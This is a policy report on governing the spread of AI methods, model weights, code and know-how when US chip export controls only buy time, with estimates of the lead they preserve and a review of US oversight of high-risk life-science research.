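# Governing the spread of AI methods and model weights when chip controls buy only time

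## What can spread besides chips

Current artificial intelligence (AI) models get their abilities mainly from training on examples, with very little coming from rules written by programmers. Training requires specialised chips, large amounts of data, and methods for using both to produce a working model. The United States restricts who may buy the most advanced of these chips, chiefly to slow AI development in China. These chip controls buy time, but the methods, the finished models and the people who know how to build them still move through publication, downloads, paid accounts, conversations and changes of employer. Much of what moves is dual-use knowledge, meaning information with legitimate uses that could also help someone cause serious harm or gain a military advantage. Whether anyone can govern its spread depends first on what is spreading.

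### Inputs and products

Researchers usually count three inputs to an AI system. Compute is processing power. Data is the text, images, code and human ratings that a model learns from. Methods are the techniques for designing, training and running the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build a model. They collect and clean data, then feed it through the model in a stage called pre-training, which uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Whenever the model makes a mistake, the training program adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between the simple processing units inside it. In post-training, developers refine the result with selected examples or with rewards for good answers, which takes less compute but a lot of skilled labour. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions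 of dollars.

The main product is the full set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model. A developer can let anyone download the weights, which makes the model open-weight, or can keep them and sell hosted access, which lets customers use the model through an app or a programming interface (API) that other software can call. Either way, users receive outputs, meaning the text, code or images the model returns. Developers also write source code, the human-readable programs that train the model, run it and turn it into a product.

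*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US policy research organisation RAND, uses the term "algorithmic insight" for a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to train or run. Its examples range from major advances, such as the transformer, the network design behind most current models, to small ones, such as the discovery that adding "let's think step by step" to a question changes how some models answer it. Another example is a finding about how to divide a fixed training budget between a bigger model and more data. Although the term also covers know-how, this report treats know-how separately because a researcher can write a method down, while know-how stays in the heads of people who have done the work. It includes knowing which settings failed last time and what to try when a training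 run goes wrong.

Methods matter to chip controls because better ones let a developer do more with the chips it already has. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, which is roughly a threefold gain in efficiency each year. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it, so at that rate a laboratory with a third of its rival's chips would draw level if its methods were a year ahead. The RAND team gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training on about a tenth of the compute. The example is looser than it sounds because DeepSeek's published figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts put its total spending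 on hardware well above $500 million.

### Why chips are the easy case

*Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, gives three reasons why a government can control compute. Compute is detectable, since nobody can buy and run tens of thousands of advanced chips unnoticed. It is excludable, since chips are physical goods that a seller can withhold from a particular buyer. It is also quantifiable, since officials can count the chips.

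Chip controls also benefit from how few companies make what chips depend on. The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured this concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of every firm's percentage share of a market. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. A single company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so that market scores 10,000. Advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, scores 8,100 because one firm does about 90% of it. High-bandwidth memory, with three makers, scores 4,174. Use of frontier models scores only about 1,150, equivalent to nearly nine equal firms. This figure is based on whose models customers use, so it understates how many organisations could use a leaked method.

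An inspector has much less to look for with algorithms than with chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) compares the resources that go into AI by how specialised they are and how much physical space they take up. High-end chips are specialised and bulky. Algorithms for large-scale AI are also fairly specialised, but they take up little space, as does data.

A seller also gives up each chip it sells, so a thousand chips sold to one buyer are a thousand fewer for others. But when a researcher explains a method to someone at another laboratory, both of them know it. Nothing is missing from the first laboratory, so its managers may never learn that the method was shared.

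### How each thing is copied and recalled

| What spreads | How people copy it | Can anyone recall it? | Who holds it | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | They read a paper, hear an explanation, see a screen, or work it out again independently | No | A few researchers at first; the whole field after publication | The author or employer, before disclosure |
| Source code | They copy files | Only in part, through takedown requests | Engineering staff; anyone, after a leak | The developer; code-hosting sites, in part |
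| Model weights | They transfer one very large body of data | Not once copies are outside the developer's control | The developer; anyone, after open release | The developer, before release or theft; hosting sites, in part |
| Hosted access | They open an account; the weights stay put | Yes, by closing the account | Customers have use of the model, and the developer keeps it | The developer, or a government with power over it |
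| Outputs | They save the answers, by hand or by script | No | Every user has their own | The developer, by limiting accounts and volume |
| Know-how | They teach colleagues or change jobs | No | People who have built such systems | Employers and governments, in part |

Two examples show the gap between the first and third rows. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a training method that did much to make chatbots usable. Developers have people compare pairs of a model's answers, train a second model to predict their preferences, then adjust the first model until the second one scores it highly. That is the core of the method, and anyone who hears it in conversation can pass it on. Model weights are much harder to move. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi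 K3* (Leung, 2026) described it as the largest open-weight model in the world. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to the software developer Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, which takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second and about two weeks at ten megabits per second.

Moonshot gave Kimi K3 away, but for a developer that wants to keep its weights, their large size helps prevent theft. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes limits that the company, which makes the Claude models, set in May 2025 on how fast data can leave the systems that store its weights. A thief would have to send out so much data that the traffic would reveal the theft, or send it so slowly that staff would have time to notice. Anthropic called these limits preliminary and combined them with a rule that two people must approve any access to the weights. No comparable limit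 works on insights shared in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. Their workshop participants thought even the transformer's central mechanism could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

Stolen weights are also useful immediately to anyone with the machines to run them. A stolen method produces nothing until somebody with enough chips, data and engineers trains a model with it, but it then improves every later model too. RAND researchers conclude that some methods are worth more than any single model, provided the recipient can use them. The need for chips to train a model is one reason chip controls still matter after a method has leaked.

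Source code lies somewhere between the two, and a 2026 leak showed how little a developer can do once it is out. On March 31, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), a routine update to Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code included a debugging file that pointed to the tool's complete source code, nearly 2,000 files. Within hours people had copied it across the code-sharing site GitHub. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* reported that more than 8,100 takedown requests followed and that copies kept circulating anyway. ForkLog's *Anthropic Accidentally Deletes Thousands of GitHub Repositories Amid Claude Code Leak*, citing TechCrunch, reported that the requests also removed thousands of code collections by mistake. The leak contained no weights, and Anthropic said it exposed no sensitive customer data, but competitors got a detailed look at how the company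 builds an AI agent and at unreleased features.

Weights on public sites are no easier to recall. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can find a copy that someone else has stored. Developers also cannot make users install a fix. So far, weights have spread less through theft than through release. As of December 2025, no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed, though some may have gone undetected. Developers routinely release weights, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed models.

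Hosted access is the only channel a developer can shut after opening it. The developer can close an account, cap the number of requests or change the model for every user at once, but it cannot recall outputs it has already sent. In distillation, a developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs, without needing the teacher's weights. Some researchers have tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Companies routinely distil their own models, and the dispute is over distilling another company's model against its terms of use. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, FBI and CISA, warned that six China-based firms had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale to extract their capabilities, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation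 Attacks* (2026) reported. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it does not by itself advance the frontier, but it lets followers catch up cheaply.

People can also spread AI methods. RAND consulted 20 experts in AI research, safety, and hardware and software security. Those who rated the routes by which insights escape judged the human routes highly feasible for every class of adversary, from amateurs to the most capable states. An adversary might recruit an insider, or an employee might say too much at a conference. Employers can limit how much any one person knows, but departing researchers still take what they know with them.

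### What an export control is

An export control is a law that requires government permission, called a licence, to transfer certain goods, software or information to certain foreign destinations or users. The exporter applies for a licence covering a particular transfer or set of transfers, and officials grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the system for dual-use items.

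Governments require an export licence for items that meet the technical specifications on their control lists. Officials wrote these lists mostly with hardware in mind, but Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that AI models, training data and algorithms can count as "software" or as "technology", which here means specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. Controls on technology apply only to information "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance. A basic machine-learning algorithm has so many uses that it would usually fail that test, even when the finished model that uses it is controlled. Unlisted items can still need a licence because of where they are going, for example into a chemical weapons programme.

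Export control rules generally exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, so publishing a technique tends to put it outside their scope. Transfers of software or information are usually intangible, so customs has no shipment to inspect. Authorities have to rely on audits and digital forensics, often after the transfer, and Brockmann notes that some researchers may not realise they are exporters.

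### Two different aims

Arguments about controlling AI often conflate two aims that call for different measures. A government may want to keep a lead over a rival state, or it may want to keep a dangerous capability, such as practical help with making a biological weapon, from everyone. Delaying the rival by a year achieves the first aim even if the rival eventually catches up. Preventing misuse leaves far less room for failure, because one copy in the wrong hands can be enough, and the person misusing it may be a citizen of the country imposing the controls. Delay helps with this second aim mainly if someone uses the time to prepare defences. Governments have commercial motives too, and SIPRI lists protecting the competitiveness of a state's own AI industry among the purposes of these controls.

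An open-weight model a few months behind the frontier leaves the leading country's lead intact, but anyone with suitable hardware can run it and strip out its safeguards with further training. Chip controls do little to prevent this, since adapting a finished model takes far less compute than building one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out post-training and prompting methods because they are cheap enough for a small team, or one person, to make a public model more capable.

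Preventing misuse can conflict with keeping a lead over a rival state. Suppose a laboratory finds a way to make released weights resist harmful retraining. A government worried about misuse would want every developer to adopt it, including those in the rival state, but a government concerned only with its lead might hesitate to share anything that improves a rival's products. Export licensing depends on the foreign destination and recipient, so it is better suited to protecting a lead over a rival than to preventing misuse by anyone.

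Rules on AI methods and model weights could copy or avoid parts of three precedents. The first is oversight of dual use research of concern (DURC), which is life-science research whose results someone could directly misuse with serious effects. Institutions review certain experiments of this kind before they begin. The second is the H5N1 case, in which the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advised on whether journals should publish two finished papers about making a bird flu virus spread between mammals. The third is the deemed-export rules, which treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The first two arose from fear of what anyone might do with the results, whereas deemed-export rules depend on the recipient's nationality.

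## Estimating how long chip controls delay a rival

Chip controls leave a rival with less computing power than the leader, so the rival reaches each level of AI capability later. The delay depends on the size of the shortage, the age of the rival's methods, and how fast chips and methods improve. Since 2022 the US government has mostly tried to increase the shortage, but in January 2026 it tried to shrink it.

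### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The United States began limiting China's access to advanced AI chips, and to the equipment for making them, in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has expanded the limits unevenly since then, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set different chip licensing requirements for different tiers of countries and controlled some model weights. Industry and allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

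In January 2026 the US administration made it possible for Nvidia to sell China the H200, a data-centre chip that the controls had blocked. The sales carried a 25% tariff, as the London policy institute Chatham House noted in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, judged in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the sales would help Chinese companies make up for their chip shortage in the short term. It doubted that the sales would keep those companies using American chips, because China was still pushing to build its own. It also expected US officials to have trouble auditing the chips once they were in China.

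A company can also use chips without importing them, by renting time in a data centre abroad and sending its training job over the internet. IST called this a path of least resistance for companies that cannot buy the hardware. A BIS rule aimed at this practice took effect on November 19, 2026, and is open for comment until January 19, 2027. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. The rule therefore covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

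"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia rates the H200 at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one. The rule also covers an operator that bought its chips for other customers but later rents more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company. Morrison Foerster reports that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also began requiring licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, but exempted buyers headquartered in the United States. The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

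China's Ministry of Commerce said the restrictions interfered with normal trade. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reported that shipments of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, had halted by the end of November. The White House adviser Kevin Hassett said the United States would tighten the controls again if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

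### Turning a shortage of chips into years

Suppose the leader's computing power grows c-fold a year and the efficiency of its methods grows a-fold. Its effective compute, which is the product of the two, then grows c·a-fold a year. The rival has k times less computing power and uses methods that are d years old. Methods that old are a^d times less efficient, so the rival's effective compute is k·a^d times smaller than the leader's. The delay, D, is the number of years the leader took to grow by that factor. In other words, it is how long ago the leader was where the rival is now. Taking logarithms gives the number of years:

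D = (ln k + d ln a) / ln(c·a)

An illustrative rival has a tenfold shortage of computing power (k = 10) and methods one year old (d = 1). The leader's computing power grows fourfold a year (c = 4) and its methods improve threefold a year (a = 3). The rival's effective compute is therefore 10 × 3 = 30 times smaller than the leader's, which grows 4 × 3 = 12-fold a year. Growing 30-fold at that rate takes 1.37 years, which is the rival's delay. Its older methods account for 0.44 years of the delay and its chip shortage accounts for the rest. If methods instead improve sixfold a year, the shortfall is 60-fold and the yearly growth is 24-fold, so the delay is 1.29 years, of which older methods account for 0.56.

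The values of k and d are illustrative, but c can come from current data. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The table gives the delay for both growth rates, still assuming a tenfold shortage and methods one year old. Its parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.

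| Yearly growth in compute (c) | Yearly gain from methods (a) | Delay from fewer chips | Delay from older methods | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (Anthropic's spending) | 3 | 0.93 years | 0.44 years | 1.37 years |
| 4 (Anthropic's spending) | 6 | 0.72 years | 0.56 years | 1.29 years |
| 3 (OpenAI's spending) | 3 | 1.05 years | 0.50 years | 1.55 years |
| 3 (OpenAI's spending) | 6 | 0.80 years | 0.62 years | 1.42 years |

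Spending is an imperfect measure of training compute. It includes the cost of serving customers, and the amount of computing a dollar buys changes from year to year, so a company can spend four times as much without making its largest training run four times bigger. If training compute only doubled each year while methods improved sixfold, the delay in the example would be 1.65 years.

In the first row of the table, doubling the rival's chip shortage lengthens the delay by only about three months, and halving it shortens the delay by the same amount. So if H200 sales had cut a tenfold shortage to fivefold, they would have shortened the US lead by about three months. The November rule could restore those months if rented chips were having a similar effect. The main difficulty is estimating k, which depends on every chip the rival can use, including smuggled and rented ones.

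### How fast methods improve

The threefold rate comes from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND and describes past progress in language models, from 2012 to 2023. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated a rate of about sixfold. They first combined results from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of capability, because new models soon score too high on any one benchmark for it to distinguish them. To estimate how much of the improvement came from compute alone, they then compared models within three LLaMA families. Models in a family share the same methods and data but differ in training compute, so the differences in their capability show how much extra compute adds.

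The researchers used that exchange rate to convert the improvement that compute did not explain into a saving in compute. Frontier models gained 0.297 points a year on the researchers' scale from better methods. The exchange rate, averaged over the three families, was 0.168 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and undoing the logarithm gives e^1.77, which means better methods cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of about six each year.

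The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The first two LLaMA families imply gains of about fivefold and fourfold a year, but LLaMA 3.1 implies about twentyfold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of that result but had no strong reason to leave it out. The gain could be anything from nothing to fiftyfold when all three families and their margins of error are combined. When the researchers tracked the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

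More recently, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI, that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before post-training. Each laboratory would wait at a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to go further.

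Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates had usually been higher. He still described compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If better methods contributed more than half of the growth in effective training compute, a is larger than c, which fits the sixfold estimate better than the older threefold one.

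### Reaching today's level with the same chips

The delay D measures how far the rival is behind a leader that keeps improving. A government worried about one dangerous capability instead needs to know how long the rival will take to reach today's frontier with the chips it already has. Better methods have to make up the whole shortage, which takes ln k / ln a years. For a tenfold shortage, that is 2.1 years if methods improve threefold a year and 1.3 years if they improve sixfold. A rival whose methods start a year behind needs one more year in either case.

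The uncertainty in a affects the time to reach a fixed capability far more than it affects D. With compute growing fourfold a year, raising a from no gain to fiftyfold shortens D only from 1.66 years to 1.17, because better methods help the leader as well. Over the same range, the time to reach a fixed capability goes from never to seven months. Chip controls are therefore more reliable for keeping a lead over a rival than for denying it a capability.

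Kaplan's disclosure shows that the compute needed for strong models was already lower than many people thought. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Its example was Plan A, a proposal to publish advances in methods while monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. The less compute a strong model needs, the sooner someone can train one on an unmonitored cluster.

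A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest ones could have used more. He supposed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that the methods that became available in 2026 make training three times as efficient. Both figures are guesses, but if they are right, a developer with those methods would still need 10^26 operations to match Fable 5.0. Running at 40% of their rated speed, 30,000 H200s would take a little over three months to perform that many operations. The 760 or so that the November rule allows without a licence would take more than ten years.

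### The gap that tests have found

On July 23, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint test of Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's large open-weight model (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The test included ExploitBench, which gives a model a known software vulnerability and measures how far it gets towards a working attack, and a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break through.

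The overall scores below come from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), and all other results come from *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed US models |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome (out of 41) | 0 | About 20 |
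| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

Kimi K3 was still the strongest open-weight model on ExploitBench, where the previous best had scored 24%. Woodward and Rogoyski add that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The testers switched off system-level safeguards on the American models to measure their full capabilities, so ordinary customers would not get the same results from those models. Kimi K3's overall score comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, which leaves a wide margin of error.

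A large difference in scores can correspond to a short time lag, because the best models can improve sharply within a few months. AISI estimated the lag directly and found that two other Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a similar gap for GLM-5.3 on an index kept by Epoch AI.

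Moonshot released the weights of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November 2026. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it did about as well on three new simulated networks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July while openly available models had become more capable.

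These gaps are much shorter than the delays in the worked example. With compute growing fourfold a year and methods threefold, a delay of four to seven months implies that the rival has only about two to four times less effective compute, whereas the example assumed thirty times less. One possible explanation is that the shortage in training compute is smaller than tenfold, which is easier to believe now that Anthropic has disclosed how little compute many of its models take. Another is that the rival distills American models.

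The tests also leave out models that laboratories have not released. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, points out that Kaplan's charts include three internal Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. The gap between laboratories may therefore be larger than the gap between their released models, although Chinese laboratories may have unreleased models too.

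### Whether the controls still hold the lead

Chatham House argues that the controls are losing their effect. Smuggling is reportedly widespread, with Malaysia and Singapore among the alleged routes, and policy changes in Washington have made it hard for allies to plan. Its main argument is that better methods let developers get more out of the chips they have, as DeepSeek did with improved memory management and synthetic data (training data generated by a model). Chatham House also thinks that a country's advantage will increasingly depend on how widely it uses AI, and smaller models are often good enough for that. It recommends adding limits on cloud access and on the use of finished models.

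AISI's estimate fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, which supports this view. But Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit the compute Chinese companies have, and the Kimi K3 results show that a clear gap remained in July 2026. Tao cites a CNBC report that restricted access to Nvidia chips, together with efforts against distillation, could widen the gap through 2027. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst quoted in the same article, expects the gap to last "for quite some time" because large training clusters are so expensive.

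China's own chips are the other way to close the gap, and so far they have helped more with running models than with training them. One analyst quoted by Tao says that chips from Huawei and Cambricon can already handle many inference tasks (running a finished model). Xiang names the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, as the remaining bottleneck in manufacturing. SMIC, a major Chinese chip manufacturer, reported capacity equivalent to about 1.12 million eight-inch wafers a month at the end of September 2026, up about 10% from 1.02 million a year earlier. The figure covers all kinds of chips, so it is weak evidence about AI chips, but the growth is small next to the three- or fourfold yearly growth in what leading American laboratories spend on compute.

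If the rival's compute grows more slowly than the leader's, the shortage grows every year. Suppose the leader's compute grows fourfold a year and the rival's threefold. The ratio k then rises by a third a year, which adds about six weeks to the delay each year if methods improve threefold a year. Smuggling, renting or new licences would shorten the delay.

On this evidence, the controls probably still hold back Chinese training, but the lead they help protect is months long on the capabilities that AISI and Epoch AI measured. Nobody knows how many of those months the controls caused. Chinese laboratories might have trailed American ones without controls, and the tests cannot separate the effect of the chip shortage from other causes of the gap.

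### Compute for users and experiments

The formula treats all of a rival's chips as available for training, but the rival also needs chips to serve its users. More than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to an official estimate that Tao cites. Domestic inference chips can free better chips for training, so they are more useful to Chinese laboratories than their training performance would suggest. An outsider who knows only a company's total number of chips cannot tell how the company divides them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish this division and includes a first snapshot of Anthropic's own.

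A rival with few chips may also gain less than the leader from the same method. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. He illustrates this with invented numbers in which mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network at a time, makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test for this effect, so their estimate assumes that methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale.

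Chips also affect how quickly a rival can find new methods, because researchers have to run experiments to learn which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress in methods as proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. With the same labour and a tenth of the research compute, a laboratory would improve its methods at about 35% of the leader's pace. If it learned nothing from anyone else, its methods would fall almost eight months further behind every year, and d would keep growing along with the effects of the chip shortage. A laboratory that can read the leader's papers or hire its researchers can skip many of those experiments.

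## Reviewing research before it starts: the life-science model

Nobody can withdraw a research method once it is published, so a government that fears a result may try to review the work before it begins. The United States has done this in biology for more than a decade, mainly by attaching conditions to research grants. Officials have rewritten the conditions several times, largely because it is hard to define dangerous experiments in advance without including ordinary ones.

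### From the Fink report to the 2017 framework

The idea goes back to *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), by a committee of the US National Academies under the geneticist Gerald Fink. The Fink report named seven classes of experiment that deserved review before they started, including work that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a disease-causing microbe spread or escape detection. The classes applied to microbes of any species. The committee wanted universities' existing biosafety committees to review proposals first, and it preferred to leave decisions about publication to scientists and journals. It also proposed the advisory board that became the NSABB.

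The report had no legal force. The government issued its first DURC policy in March 2012, during the dispute over the two H5N1 papers. It required federal agencies to search their portfolios for projects that combined one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins with one of seven types of experiment, which resembled Fink's classes. Officials then had to judge whether each matching project met the definition of DURC. If safeguards could not reduce the risk enough, an agency could classify the work, withdraw its funding or ask the researchers to leave details out of their papers.

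A companion policy in 2014 moved the first check to universities and other research institutions. Scientists had to tell their institution when they worked with a listed agent, and a committee of at least five people decided whether the project was DURC. The institution then agreed on safeguards with the agency funding the work.

The list of 15 left out the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. In October 2014 the government stopped funding certain experiments on those viruses and on influenza while it worked out another rule. The White House published guidance in January 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) put it into practice that December. The guidance replaced the list with a description. A project needed extra review if researchers could reasonably expect it to create, transfer or use a pathogen that had been made more transmissible or virulent and was likely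 both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. Staff at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the part of HHS that pays for most of this research, referred such proposals to an HHS committee before awarding a grant. Surveillance and vaccine production were exempt.

COVID-19 exposed a weakness in that description, since a virus with a low fatality rate spread fast enough to kill millions. In 2022 the NSABB drafted a proposal to review work on a wider range of pathogens, including less lethal ones, as Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the New York Times.

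### The 2024 policy and the order that replaced it

In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) merged the DURC policies and the 2017 guidance. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need special review, though the rules were narrower than a proposal from the year before.

The merged policy had two categories. Category 1 covered DURC, with a much longer list of agents and nine types of outcome. Category 2 covered pathogens with pandemic potential that research might make more dangerous, and extinct ones that researchers might recreate. It also lowered the severity threshold, so a pathogen that caused only moderate disease could qualify.

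The lead scientist flagged a project in either category when applying for funding and kept checking as the work went on. If the agency wanted to fund the project, the institution's review committee confirmed the category, then worked with the scientist to weigh the risks against the benefits and draft a risk-mitigation plan. The funding agency approved the plan for Category 1 projects. Category 2 projects also went to a panel at the agency's parent department, which advised on whether to fund them.

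A risk-mitigation plan could change the experiment's design, add physical security or training, and require regular checks. It also had to cover how the scientists would communicate their results responsibly, for example by leaving out some details or delaying publication. An institution that broke the rules could lose funding for the project and for its other life-science research.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on May 5, 2025, the day before this policy was due to take effect. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy and required them to deal with "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Gain-of-function experiments give an organism a new or stronger property, and Gillum, Knight and Vogel note in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (2025) that most of them are routine laboratory work. The order targeted experiments that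 make an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible.

NIH announced that it would end support for such research in countries of concern and countries without adequate oversight, and suspend support for the rest, according to the University of Maine. It also told all grant holders to check their ongoing projects. The replacement policy was due in early September 2025, but OSTP did not approve it until July 20, 2026.

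### Review under the 2026 policy

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban applies to work that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. Most of the outcomes, such as evading immunity, resisting treatment or spreading more easily, would be familiar to readers of the Fink report. The policy also bans re-creating extinct pathogens and creating "mirror" organisms, which are microbes built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life.

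Work that "could potentially result in" one of the outcomes may still get money after review. A proposal goes through these steps:

1. The lead scientist decides whether the project is dangerous, potentially dangerous or neither, and attests to the answer in writing. A designated official at the institution certifies the application.
2. If the project may be dangerous, the scientist and the institution's review committee write an initial analysis of risks and benefits before applying.
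3. The funding agency checks the attestations on all the proposals it is considering and looks for projects that scientists failed to flag. For a potentially dangerous one, it asks for a full assessment and a risk-mitigation plan.
4. A single independent board for the whole government reviews these documents. It should normally make a recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 for urgent work on a declared emergency or national security.
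5. The agency decides. If it funds the work, the institution's committee checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan.

A scientist who discovers that a project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours.

In 2024 the risk-mitigation plan allowed a dangerous project to go ahead with safeguards, but the 2026 plan must change the experiment to prevent the dangerous outcome. It may also restrict access to laboratories and materials, tighten cybersecurity, limit technology transfers and require the scientists to tell a journal's publisher about the work before submitting a paper.

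The policy has little else on publication. If a journal asks, authors must describe their precautions and the outcome of the institution's review in the cover letter. Journals "should consider" setting up their own procedures, and editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual. Institutions must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. But the policy gives no board the power to stop a paper, so a journal that receives a worrying manuscript still has to decide for itself what to do.

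The penalties are heavier and more specific than in 2024. An institution or scientist that deliberately makes a false statement, or fails to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result, can lose current federal funding and be barred from new life-science funding for up to five years. The board may audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which scientists answered "no". Grant agreements must also make compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay. That term comes from the False Claims Act, under which someone who knowingly lies to get federal money can owe three times the government's losses.

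NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote in the Wall Street Journal that funding agencies would no longer grade their own homework, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a Science article. That is only partly true, because the agencies set up the board, government officials sit on it alongside outside experts, and it can only make recommendations. But the board must publish its members' names and an annual report, which makes it harder for an agency to ignore its advice quietly.

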